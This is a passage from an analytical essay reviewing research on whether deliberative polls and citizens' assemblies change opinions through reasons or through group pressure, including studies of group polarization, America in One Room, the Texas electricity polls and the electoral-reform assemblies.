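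The timing of the surveys also affects what researchers see. Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll held near Brussels in 2009, brought together 348 participants from across the European Union to discuss immigration and climate change. The organizers surveyed them four times, and Sanders (2012) reports the averages in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for fighting climate change even at the economy's expense rose from 5.87 at recruitment in April to 6.29 on arrival and 6.65 at the end of the event, then fell to 6.32 in August. More than half of the rise by the end of the event therefore happened before the small-group discussions began. The same is true of opinions about immigration and of how serious people thought each problem was.

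If there had been only two surveys, one in April and one at the end, all of these changes would have appeared to result from the event. Some of the early rise may be a retest effect. The control group was surveyed only in April and August, so we don't know how its members would have answered in between.

Familiarity with the topic could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Most people know roughly what a debate about immigration or an airport involves, so a briefing document and a few conversations at home may be enough for them to revise their views. A scheme for sharing property tax or a choice between exporting gas and using it domestically means little until somebody explains it. If this explanation is right, opinions should change early on familiar topics and late on obscure ones. The New Haven and Europolis results fit this pattern, but a handful of topics is a weak test.

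### Five explanations for Europolis

Europolis participants ended up friendlier to immigration and more willing to pay for climate policy than the control group, by a little under 0.4 points on each scale after statistical adjustment. They also came to think better of the European Union, which was not one of the two topics. Sanders tested five explanations for these changes, and none accounted for them.

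One possible explanation for the effects is that people who agree to attend are easier to persuade. Sanders reweighted the participants to match the control group in gender, education and interest in politics, and the effects remained. Sanders acknowledges that this can't rule out a difference in open-mindedness between the two groups.

To test the other four explanations, Sanders compared participants with one another. If learning changes minds, the participants who learned most should have changed their opinions most, and if good discussion does, so should members of the groups with the best discussions. Sanders also looked at pressure to conform to the group, and at how far people said that the documents, experts, politicians and informal conversations had clarified their thinking. This gave about 70 possible links between a cause and an opinion. Three or four would be expected to be statistically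 significant by chance alone, and four were, including one that ran in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

This is weaker evidence against the four explanations than it seems. A comparison among participants can only detect causes that affected some of them more than others. If everyone heard the same persuasive talk on climate change and moved by the same amount, the talk would account for the whole average shift, but the comparison would not detect its effect. The measures were also crude. Sanders had to judge the quality of each discussion from its participants' ratings, because the project could afford to analyze recordings of only seven of the 25 groups.

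Sanders suggests that participants may sense which opinions are welcome, because liberal-minded academics usually organize these events, however hard they try to be neutral. That would explain why people viewed the European Union more favorably after a friendly three-day event near Brussels that the EU funded. But Sanders also notes that an earlier EU-wide deliberative poll, Tomorrow's Europe, had no such effect. This counts against the explanation, although that poll's topic, Turkey's entry into the EU, may have drawn attention to the union's difficulties. Sanders proposes a useful experiment in which organizers run events that differ only in their ethos.

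### What people said to one another

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, looked for causes of opinion change in the conversations themselves. He analyzed 264 people in 15 groups from an online deliberative poll held before the 2004 American presidential primaries. Participants discussed Iraq, trade and the economy by voice, without seeing one another. Software and human coders went through 75 hours of transcripts and marked who was speaking to whom and whether the speaker gave reasons. Speakers gave some justification for 89 percent of the statements they addressed to a particular person, compared with 69 percent of those they addressed to the whole group.

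Westwood counted the justified statements each participant received from people more liberal or more conservative than themselves. On all four issues with suitable data, each additional statement from a more liberal person was associated with a liberal shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative people were associated with smaller conservative shifts on three of the four issues.

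This looks like the kind of change Neblo wanted, in which one person gives another a reason and the other moves, but some of it is probably mean reversion. A very conservative participant has more liberals in the group to argue with, so she tends to hear more liberal arguments. She will also tend to give a less conservative answer the second time, whatever anyone says to her, because her first answer was extreme. Westwood adjusts for how far each person started from the middle of the group, but not for which side they started on. Westwood also adjusts for party, but that removes only part of the problem.

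Goyal and colleagues had far more groups to work with. They used transcripts from *Shaping Our Future*, an online event held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. Its 617 participants discussed eight proposals, among them a wealth tax and a grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored 6,232 statements on three things:

- support: whether the speaker opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2)
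- justification: how far the speaker backed up the point with examples or anecdotes (1 to 5)
- novelty: whether the statement added new ideas or perspectives (1 to 5)

Support is hard to judge. Four graduate students scored 40 of the statements and all agreed on only 15, though the model's scores were at least as close to their consensus as a typical student's were.

Goyal and colleagues averaged the scores for each group on each proposal, which gave 460 cases, and compared them with the change in the group's average opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. They adjusted for the group's starting opinion, the number of statements and the proposal. Leaving out the terms that turned out not to matter, the result was

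predicted shift = (1.60 + 0.47 × J) × S + adjustments

where S is how supportive the statements were and J is how well justified they were, both measured from the average. Take two groups with average justification, one of which spoke half a point more supportively than the other. The formula predicts that its opinion rose by 0.8 points more. If both groups scored a point above average on justification, the predicted gap is about 1.0, and if both scored a point below, it is about 0.6. Novelty made no detectable difference to this relationship, though Goyal and colleagues warn that they may have measured it badly. An argument can be new to the conversation and still be familiar to everyone who read the briefing document.

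All this evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned some groups to hear well-justified support and others to hear bare assertions. Some people might have spoken in favor of a proposal because the briefing document had already changed their minds.

Goyal and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by looking only at participants who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28 percent of a group, because their opinions could not have shaped the statements. These participants' opinions still moved with what they heard, by 1.19 points for each point of support, and the link with justification was even stronger. Since the platform assigned people to groups at random, this is decent evidence that speakers influence listeners.

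This evidence is not conclusive, because people choose whether to speak. Someone who finds the others convincing may stay silent, while someone who finds them exasperating speaks up and so is not counted in the silent group. Discussion can also change minds without giving people reasons. A listener may go along with the majority, or be moved by a vivid anecdote that proves nothing but would still score high for justification.

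### Do those who learn most change most?

If information changes minds, we would expect the people who learned most to change their opinions most. In Manchester, better-informed participants had changed more, but Luskin and colleagues measured how much people knew, not how much they had learned. Sanders tested both knowledge gain and final knowledge score for Europolis. Neither predicted opinion change, apart from one unexpected negative relationship on how serious people thought immigration was.

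People who learned more did not change their opinions more, even when Westwood ignored the direction of change. Westwood checked this because learning might push different people in different directions, so that its effects cancel out in the averages. Westwood suggests that the results differ from those of other deliberative polls because the topics differ. Americans already had firm opinions about Iraq in 2004, whereas many polls cover topics that people know almost nothing about at the start.

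In New Haven, learning and opinion change went together on revenue sharing, but not in proportion. The groups that discussed it in the morning gained 40 percentage points on the factual questions by half-time. The afternoon groups gained only 19 points from then until the end of the weekend, but their opinions moved just as far. On the airport, participants gained about 16 points over the whole weekend with little net change of opinion. These figures are rough because there were only two factual questions on each topic.

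The Tanzanian video is the cleanest test because its viewers were chosen at random. They gained about 39 percent as much knowledge as people who also went to the event. If opinions changed in proportion to knowledge, the video alone should have lowered support for cash payments by about 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.01. But its margin of error just includes 0.11, and the same is true of the estimate for selling gas abroad. The result is evidence against opinions changing in proportion to knowledge, but it doesn't rule that out.

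Quizzes may also test the wrong knowledge. The New Haven questions covered such things as the region's population and how the aviation authority classified the airport. Such questions are easy to score because they have correct answers, but hardly anyone's opinion depends on them. Farrar and colleagues distinguish facts of this kind from debatable beliefs about how the world works, which may matter more. The students who gave up their opposition to affirmative action had learned that most of the policies on offer involved no quotas, which a question about population size would not have detected.

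## Do groups push their members to conform or to extremes?

A group can change people's opinions without giving them any good reason. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to choose which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a task they normally got wrong less than 1 percent of the time. He put one subject among seven people who were secretly working for him. When the others agreed on a plainly wrong line, subjects gave a wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time. If just one other person chose correctly, subjects made three-quarters fewer errors. They also made far fewer mistakes when they could answer in private.

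Nobody in these experiments gave reasons for their answers, and an honest discussion about the lines would presumably have helped. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) describes Asch's results but argues that discussion has its own danger.

### Sunstein's law

Sunstein's "law" is that after talking to one another, members of a group tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. People who mildly favor gun control, for example, come to favor it strongly. If they simply conformed, they would end up near the group's starting average.

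Researchers studying risk discovered that discussion tended to push groups further in the direction they already leaned. In 1961, when most people assumed that committees were more cautious than individuals, James Stoner gave graduate students of industrial management a set of dilemmas, such as how sound a new company would have to be before someone should leave a secure job to join it. The students answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then answered privately again. Twelve of the 13 groups shifted toward taking more risk. In their final private answers, 39 percent of the students had become more willing to take risks and 16 percent more cautious. Later experiments found that discussion made groups more cautious on other dilemmas, such as whether to marry. The best predictor of the shift was the group's initial leaning, and groups that leaned further at the start shifted further.

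Sunstein gives two explanations. One is that group members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose six people mildly favor a policy, and each can think of three arguments for it and one against. After an hour together, one of them may have heard ten new arguments in favor and only two or three against. She will then support the policy more strongly, which is reasonable given what she has heard.

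The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and be seen, as holding a certain position relative to the group, such as a little bolder than average. When they learn that the others are just as bold, they take a bolder position. In support of this, researchers have found that telling people what others think, with no discussion, produces about half the usual shift. But Sunstein points out that other people's opinions are also evidence about the right answer, so someone who shifts on hearing them isn't necessarily protecting her image.

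Both explanations imply that groups won't always polarize, because missing arguments can be supplied and people who answer in private have less reason to worry about how they look. Researchers have also found that groups of six, with three people from each of two opposed extremes, moved toward the middle. They moved most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on well-known controversies, such as capital punishment. Sunstein acknowledged in 1999 that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the briefing materials.

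### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the law of group polarization on political questions. (Deliberation Day is a proposal, favored by Fishkin, to hold very large numbers of small-group discussions.) They recruited 63 Colorado citizens. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative.

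The experiment was small. Sixty-three people are enough for about ten groups of six, and because group members influence one another, the evidence is closer to ten independent observations than to 63. But the result matches what Sunstein had predicted from decades of laboratory work. Liberals and conservatives may well have different reflective views, so moving apart could bring both closer to them. But a woman from Boulder heard mainly from other people from Boulder. If she would have reached a different opinion after an afternoon with people from Colorado Springs, then her final opinion depended on who was in her group, and we have no reason to treat it as her reflective view.

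Fishkin and his co-authors respond to Sunstein in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, arguing that his law of group polarization applies mainly to everyday conversation. In a deliberative poll, the briefing, the experts and the mixed groups supply arguments that participants might otherwise miss, while the confidential questionnaire and the lack of a vote limit social comparison. They add that how people reason depends on their goals. People who want to defend their side look for flaws in the other side's arguments, while those who expect to justify their opinions to others take more care to be accurate. They designed the deliberative poll to encourage this care.

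This reply is plausible, but deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways. Even if the reply is right about the outcome, we can't tell from this comparison whether the outcome came from mixing people with different views or whether moderators and briefings would have produced it in like-minded groups too.

### Like-minded groups with a moderator

Finnish researchers used an experiment in spring 2012 to distinguish between these possibilities. They asked a random sample of adults in the region of Turku 14 questions about immigration and combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most welcoming). They left out people near the middle and invited volunteers from both sides to a one-day event, which 207 people attended. Within each camp, the researchers randomly assigned people to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four opponents and four supporters.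 Everyone heard the same short factual briefing. The groups then talked for about four hours, including lunch, with a moderator and written rules about respecting other views and giving reasons for their own.

Opponents of immigration in the mixed groups became much more welcoming, moving from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents who talked only to other opponents also became more welcoming, rising 0.67 points from an average of 5.05. Supporters in mixed groups did not shift. Only supporters in like-minded groups moved as Sunstein's law predicts, becoming slightly more welcoming. The researchers concluded that the rules of deliberation can offset the effects of talking only with like-minded people.

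The control group complicates this conclusion. Its 369 members answered the same questions without attending, and their opinions changed too. Opponents became more welcoming by 0.49 points and supporters less welcoming by 0.51. At least some of this is probably mean reversion, since the researchers had selected people whose first answers were far from the middle. After subtracting the controls' changes, opponents in like-minded groups moved by only 0.18 points on a 14-point scale, so talking among themselves apparently had very little effect. Supporters in like-minded groups became more welcoming while comparable controls became less welcoming, so deliberation polarized them by more than half a point. In the mixed groups, opponents still moved by 1.3 points.

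On this reading, Sunstein's law held for supporters of immigration but not for opponents. Spending a day with fellow opponents did not make people more hostile to immigration, which differs from the result in Colorado Springs. Opponents in mixed groups moved 1.1 points further than those in like-minded groups, but they also began further from the middle and so had more room for mean reversion.

Other factors may also explain why the Finnish opponents didn't polarize. Sunstein reports that groups polarize more when their members feel loyal to one another, but these opponents were strangers, and the organizers never told them how they had assigned people to groups. Some opponents may also have given the answers they thought a university wanted, although the questionnaires were anonymous.

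Another Finnish experiment tested moderation more directly. It divided 187 Finnish-speaking Finns into like-minded groups to discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups had discussion rules and a facilitator, and others had neither. The groups with neither tended to polarize, while rules and facilitation reduced the effect. Since all the groups were like-minded, exposure to opposing views within some groups can't explain the difference. We don't know whether the rules or the facilitators caused it, because each group had either both or neither.

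*Deliberation and polarization* (2023) systematically reviews 80 published studies from 1966 to 2022, ranging from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Discussion did not consistently reduce polarization. It generally did in studies designed according to the theory of deliberative democracy, while other kinds of discussion increased polarization more often. Depolarization was also associated with the mix of people in a group and the presence of facilitators.

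However, the studies being compared differ in many respects, including their participants, topics and the academic discipline of the researchers. Political scientists who believe in deliberation ran many of the studies that found depolarization, and journals may be less willing to publish studies that don't find it. The review also found that few researchers had measured how good the discussions were, and few had tested explanations for why deliberation reduces polarization.

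The task may matter too. Stoner asked his groups to reach a unanimous decision, so they had to deal with any dissenters. The Colorado experiment therefore differs from a deliberative poll mainly in ways that researchers have shown to matter, and I think the most important is that a poll's groups mix people with different views. But no single experiment has varied the mix of views, the moderation and the task one at a time, so we don't know how much of the contrast each explains.

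### What happened in 372 small groups

If deliberative polls prevent group pressure from distorting opinions, their small groups should show little distortion. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 372 small groups from 21 polls, including Manchester, New Haven and Europolis. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They scored all opinions from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and looked for three kinds of distortion.

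Homogenization means that a group's opinions become more alike. They measured it by the fall in the standard deviation:

homogenization = spread before − spread after

Polarization means that the group's average moves toward the nearer end of the scale:

polarization = (average after − average before) × side

where side is 1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below.

Domination means that the group's average moves toward the initial opinions of its more advantaged members:

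domination = (average after − average before) × direction

where direction is 1 if the advantaged members began above the group's average and −1 if they began below it. The advantaged members are men, people with more education than the median participant, or people with higher incomes.

Take a group that starts at an average of 0.60, while its men start at 0.70. If the group ends at 0.65, it scores 0.05 for both polarization and domination by men. If it ends at 0.50, it scores −0.10 for both, and Luskin and colleagues call these negative scores moderation and opposition. (A group that swings from 0.60 to 0.10 also counts as moderating, even though it finishes much further from neutral.)

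| Distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | 46.6% | −0.015 |

These scores are very small. In a group of 20, two people who each move a tenth of the scale toward the middle can produce a homogenization score of 0.015, which is more than the average. The typical participant's opinion shifted by about a fifth of the scale, so the scores aren't small for lack of movement. Groups moved away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than toward it, and away from the views of their advantaged members slightly more often than toward them.

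This is good evidence that Sunstein's law does not describe deliberative polls. Luskin and colleagues also take it as evidence that participants were mostly weighing the merits and so moving toward their reflective views, which they call "full-consideration" attitudes. They argue that social pressure should produce all three distortions most of the time, whereas weighing the merits should produce each about half the time, which is close to the observed rates. They expect half because everyday life makes some opinions too extreme, through one-sided news and like-minded friends, and leaves others too mild, through ignorance and inattention.

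Conformity can also produce rates near one-half, just as it can make people swap positions. If groups follow their most confident members, and these are as likely to hold one view as another, the averages will be near zero even though nobody has weighed the arguments. Social pressure from the organizers would also go undetected if the opinions they favored were sometimes extreme and sometimes moderate. And the expectation of one-half assumes that everyday life exaggerates opinions about as much as it moderates them. Luskin and colleagues' only argument for this assumption is that they see no strong reason to think otherwise.

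They also compare each group only with its own earlier answers. Opinions became more alike even among the controls in the 2022 Meta forum, so the small amount of homogenization in these polls could easily be a retest effect. Mean reversion in the groups' averages can likewise look like moderation. It could mask a little real polarization, but not a lot, and not the kind of change that Schkade and colleagues found in Colorado.

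### America in One Room

America in One Room looked at what happens between two political parties when their supporters deliberate together, whereas the studies so far looked at what happens within a discussion group. The event brought together 526 registered voters in Dallas from September 19 to 22, 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. The control group had 844 people. Participants stayed in the same small groups of about 13 people for the whole weekend. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

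Fishkin and his co-authors classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of one party were at 0 and at least 15 percent of the other were at 10. In each party, a majority of those who took a position also had to be on the same side as the party's extreme members.

A proposal counted as depolarized if the parties' averages moved closer together or ended on the same side of the midpoint. It also counted if one party moved toward the midpoint and the other made no significant move in that direction. The table gives the average ratings for some of the 26 proposals.

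| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees in the US | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back | 3.30 → 2.44 | 7.90 → 5.32 |
| Keep DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 |
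| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government bond ("baby bonds") | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 |

Some of these changes are very large for a deliberative poll. Republican support for cutting the number of refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for baby bonds fell from 62 to 21 percent.

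*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* reports that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, though the published averages suggest 23. The parties moved significantly closer or ended on the same side on 19 proposals, or on 20 when compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed. Among the 21 proposals that were less polarized at the start, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. Fishkin and his co-authors expected roughly this, since they think partisans are most likely to have missed the other side's arguments on the issues that divide the parties most. But the parties also had a smaller gap to close on these proposals.

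Republicans moved more than Democrats overall. Among the proposals where the published averages show a narrower gap between the parties, Republicans moved more on 17 and Democrats on six. The 17 included all five immigration proposals. Most of the six were expensive proposals, such as free college tuition for students who couldn't otherwise afford it.

The most extreme partisans, those who had started at 0 or 10, also depolarized on all 26 proposals. This alone is weak evidence for an effect of deliberation, because people who start at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inward, and mean reversion guarantees that some will move. But they also depolarized relative to the control group on all 26, so deliberation did more than retesting would have. Whole-party averages are less affected by this problem, because the researchers did not select party members for their extreme answers.

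### Moving together or meeting in the middle

On 19 of the 26 proposals in Dallas, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, though sometimes one of them barely moved. The gap between the parties usually narrowed because the one that had further to go moved more, rather than because each side gave some ground. On DACA, for instance, Democrats became even more supportive, but Republicans moved almost three times as far.

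So a group can polarize in Sunstein's sense while the parties within it depolarize. The sample contained about 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans. If we weight the parties by those numbers and leave out independents, average support for DACA rose from 7.1 to 8.0. Participants leaned in favor at the start and moved further in favor, as Sunstein's law predicts. By the same calculation, opinion moved further in its initial direction on about two-thirds of the 26 proposals, although on some of them participants hardly leaned either way at the start.

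So the narrower gap between the parties does not refute Sunstein. If most participants favor DACA, the group may hear more arguments for it than against it, however balanced the briefing, and many of those arguments would be new to Republicans. But his law can't explain the shift on a $15 minimum wage. Participants initially leaned toward it, with an average of 6.3, and finished slightly against it, at 4.8. Democrats had become concerned about imposing one figure on regions with very different costs.

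### Warmer feelings

The researchers also asked participants to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). After four days together, Democrats' average rating of Republicans had risen from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats had risen from 20 to 35, both still well below the midpoint of 50. The control group's ratings stayed almost the same. Participants' ratings of their own party changed little, so they had not just become more generous to everyone.

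People with the most extreme opinions warmed the most toward the other party. Democrats who answered 0 or 10 on more than 15 of the 26 polarized proposals raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24. Only ten Republicans met the same threshold, and they raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29. Fishkin and his co-authors speculate that these people had the least serious contact with the other side beforehand. Their ratings also had the most room to rise because they started so low.

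Psychologists have long argued that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice if the groups meet as equals, cooperate, share a goal and have the support of an institution. A deliberative poll meets these conditions fairly well, because participants work together on questions for the experts and a moderator makes sure everyone gets a chance to speak. The contact itself could therefore explain the warmer feelings, whatever people learned about policy.

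### Is depolarization a sign of reflection?

Warmer feelings might explain some of the changes of opinion. A Republican who has spent three days with a likable Democrat may soften on refugees out of goodwill, and a confidential questionnaire would not prevent that, because she really has softened. Her opinion is probably better considered than before if she now takes seriously an argument she used to dismiss because of who was making it, but not if she merely feels uncomfortable disagreeing with someone she likes.

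Both parties moved in the same direction, which is some evidence that people were responding to arguments rather than being polite. Polite people would have moved toward each other's positions. On baby bonds, Democrats' support dropped by more than three points while Republicans, who already disliked the idea, came to dislike it more, which is hard to see as a compromise. Democrats had raised concerns about what such proposals would cost, given the national debt, a reason that could move members of both parties the same way.

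But people can be persuaded by an argument because it is easy to make. Sunstein describes a study of mock juries that set punitive damages against companies. Whenever jurors thought a company should pay anything, discussion tended to raise the amount, even if they had started low. Law students agreed that it was easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one, since "we need to send a powerful signal" has no equally stirring reply. Sunstein calls this "rhetorical asymmetry." Something similar could have happened with immigration in Dallas. Many participants there had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences became part of the discussion. Those experiences may have been the information that other participants lacked, but they may also have been more moving than any argument about enforcing immigration law, whatever the merits of the two sides.

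There is no good reason to assume that reflection brings people's opinions closer together. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) object to treating moderation as the desirable result of deliberation and polarization as the suspicious one. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, they found that people who became more extreme did not differ from people who became more moderate in social background or in cognitive or emotional characteristics. This is evidence against the idea that people who polarize are less thoughtful, though it does not prove that they reasoned as well as those who became more moderate.

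An example shows why they may be right. Suppose a voter cares about the welfare of refugees but opposes admitting more because she believes they won't find work. If she learns that most of them do, she should move toward admitting more. Her neighbor cares mainly about keeping his town as it is, and had assumed that few refugees would settle there. If he learns that many will, he should move the other way. Their opinions end up further apart, although each is closer to a reflective view.

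A better test of group pressure is whether people's final opinions depend on which group they were randomly assigned to. If groups strongly influence their members, people who started with similar opinions should end with different ones in different groups. In Manchester, the small groups had only a weak influence of this kind. This is the most direct evidence that deliberative polls keep the influence of a participant's particular group small. The test can't detect pressure that was the same in every group, such as the choice of arguments in the briefing or a general sense of which answers the organizers would welcome.

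## Do opinions move in a consistent direction?

A consistent direction across events can't prove that people are moving toward their reflective views. Good reasons should move opinion the same way at every event, but so should subtle pressure, if organizers put the same pressure on every small group at the events they hold.

If deliberation moves opinions toward reflective views, different groups that deliberate on the same question must move the same way, at least when they come from the same public. Opinions could also be consistent in a second sense, by moving toward certain values, such as equality or international cooperation, whatever the question. Reflective views don't require this, and some critics suspect that it happens because of who runs the events.

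### Eight polls about electricity

In the 1990s, Texas required electric utilities to find out what their customers wanted before deciding how to meet future demand for power. Most customers had hardly thought about the issue. One of the questions that led Converse to speak of nonattitudes was whether the government should leave electric power to private business. Between 1996 and 1998, eight utilities each held a deliberative poll of about 200 customers. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, treat the series as one experiment repeated eight times.

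The first three utilities had the same parent company and used nearly the same questionnaire. The table shows average support before and after each of their polls, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Topic | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the need for power through efficiency | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Build fossil fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
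| Import power from elsewhere | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.44 |
| Use renewables | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Competition among utilities is good | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.38 |
| Keep costs low | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.56 |

Luskin and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 topics. On nine of them, average opinion moved in the same direction in every poll that covered the topic. If averages had risen and fallen at random, we would expect this on only about three. The shifts were less consistent in size. Support for importing power, for example, rose by 0.25 in Abilene but only 0.07 in Corpus Christi.

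Deliberation moved Texans toward renewable energy on some measures and away from it on others. In Houston, the share of participants who wanted their utility to use more renewable energy rose from 51 to 76 percent, and the share who wanted more efficiency programs rose from 48 to 64 percent, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998). Across all eight Texas polls, the share willing to pay something extra for wind and solar power rose from 52 to 84 percent. Yet in the first three polls, participants became slightly less keen on renewables overall and saw more merit in fossil fuel plants.

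*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports which option people thought their utility should pursue first. The share choosing efficiency rose in every poll, while the share choosing renewables often fell, sometimes dramatically. Lehr and his co-authors, who watched more than 100 of the small-group discussions, think participants realized that renewables could not yet meet all of a utility's needs and that efficiency was cheap and easy to introduce. Participants' values, such as wanting enough electricity, changed much less than their choices.

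The polls were consistent, but only on specific questions. Participants wanted more renewable energy and would pay for it, but fewer of them wanted to rely on it first. Anyone predicting their considered opinions from a general rule, such as "informed people like renewables," would have got some of the answers backwards.

The eight polls featured 231 experts, of whom 141 appeared only once and none appeared every time, so Luskin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the results did not depend on a few charismatic speakers. But many of the same researchers and consultants worked on the events, so the series is less informative about the organizers' influence. There were also no control groups, and, as in New Haven, people gave their first answers by telephone and their last on paper. Any effect of that difference would have appeared in all eight polls and could have contributed to their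 agreement.

The results on competition show how a consistent shift across a few polls can be mistaken for the public's reflective view. In the first three polls, participants became less favorable to competition, although the briefing and the panels barely touched on it. By the time of the other five, deregulation had become a major political issue in Texas, and participants discussed it directly. Support for competition then rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance.

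Lehr and colleagues think in hindsight that fewer polls would have produced the same basic results, but none of the utilities was willing to rely on what another company's customers had said.

### Three assemblies, three electoral systems

Citizens' assemblies on electoral reform are a harder test, because their members spent most of a year on the subject and chose among many more options. British Columbia held one in 2004, the Netherlands in 2006, and Ontario from 2006 to 2007. Each had more than 100 members, who consulted the public before they deliberated.

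The three assemblies recommended different electoral systems. British Columbia's chose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank individual candidates in districts that elect several members. Ontario's chose a mixed-member proportional system, in which some politicians represent single districts and others come from party lists to bring each party's seats closer to its share of the vote. The Dutch assembly wanted to keep the country's proportional representation by party list but give voters more say over which of a party's candidates won seats.

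*When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011) compares the three assemblies. *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (2012), by the policy scholar Richard French, quotes the book's explanation that the Canadian assemblies reached different conclusions because "their members valued different objectives." If so, both conclusions could still reflect considered views, since different publics can have different values and problems. In British Columbia, for example, the party with the most votes lost the 1996 election, then won 77 of 79 seats in 2001 with 58 percent of the vote. Ontario had experienced nothing so extreme.

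All three assemblies ended up supporting some form of proportional representation. Both Canadian assemblies rejected, by large margins, the existing first-past-the-post system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. The three assemblies were therefore consistent in the general type of system they supported, though they differed on the specifics.

French raises a harder problem. If an assembly represents what its public would think after deliberating, then any other well-chosen assembly in British Columbia should also have picked the single transferable vote. French doubts this, and nobody can check because each place held only one assembly. In Texas, one utility's result could at least be compared with the results from neighboring utilities.

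British Columbia's result could plausibly have gone another way. Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, points out that several expert panels had recommended a mixed-member system for Canada. People who made submissions to the assembly overwhelmingly preferred that system too. But the assembly members had come to know far more about electoral systems than most of the people who addressed them, and felt able to disagree.

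Lang attended all but one of the assembly's weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of its members. She argues that they decided independently, using criteria that drew on their own experience as voters. Politicians stayed away from the working sessions, and many disliked the result because it threatened to weaken their parties. This is good evidence that neither the government nor prevailing expert opinion dictated the choice.

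It is weaker evidence about the experts who taught the members. At the first meeting, the research director, Kenneth Carty, gave a lecture called "Our Adversarial Political System." He told members that first-past-the-post forces choices into a simplistic "for or against." That same day, an observer found members of a discussion group already sympathetic to a less adversarial system. They may have arrived with that opinion, or the lecture may have given them a way to express one.

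Fournier and colleagues found no perceptible bias in how staff presented the options, but conceded that it was "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all." Two of the book's five authors, Carty and Jonathan Rose, had been the leading academic staff of the Canadian assemblies, so they were partly assessing their own teaching. French doesn't question their good faith, but he thinks teachers unintentionally bring their own values and interests to the job, and he regrets that the book did not study teachers' influence directly.

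Governments also shape the task. In Ontario, a parliamentary committee drew up principles for judging electoral systems before the assembly met, and assembly members came to analyze the options in those terms. With a different list, the same people might have chosen a different system.

### Did the wider public agree?

A referendum is a rough check on an assembly, because a public with time to debate a proposal should move at least part of the way toward its own reflective view. In 2005, 57 percent of British Columbia's voters supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60 percent it needed. Support fell to 39 percent when they voted again in 2009. Ontario's proposal won 37 percent in 2007.

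These results don't show much about what voters would have thought after deliberating. Advance polls in British Columbia found that only about a third of the population had heard of the assembly or the 2005 referendum. Fournier and colleagues blame the defeats on lack of information, since voters who knew more were more supportive. But French replies that people who already wanted reform may have been more inclined to read about it.

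The public vote that followed Ireland's assembly on abortion was more encouraging. The assembly's 99 citizen members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 64 percent of those voting favored making abortion lawful without restriction as to reason, most of them with a limit on the stage of pregnancy. In May 2018, after a parliamentary committee had examined the proposals and both sides had campaigned, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

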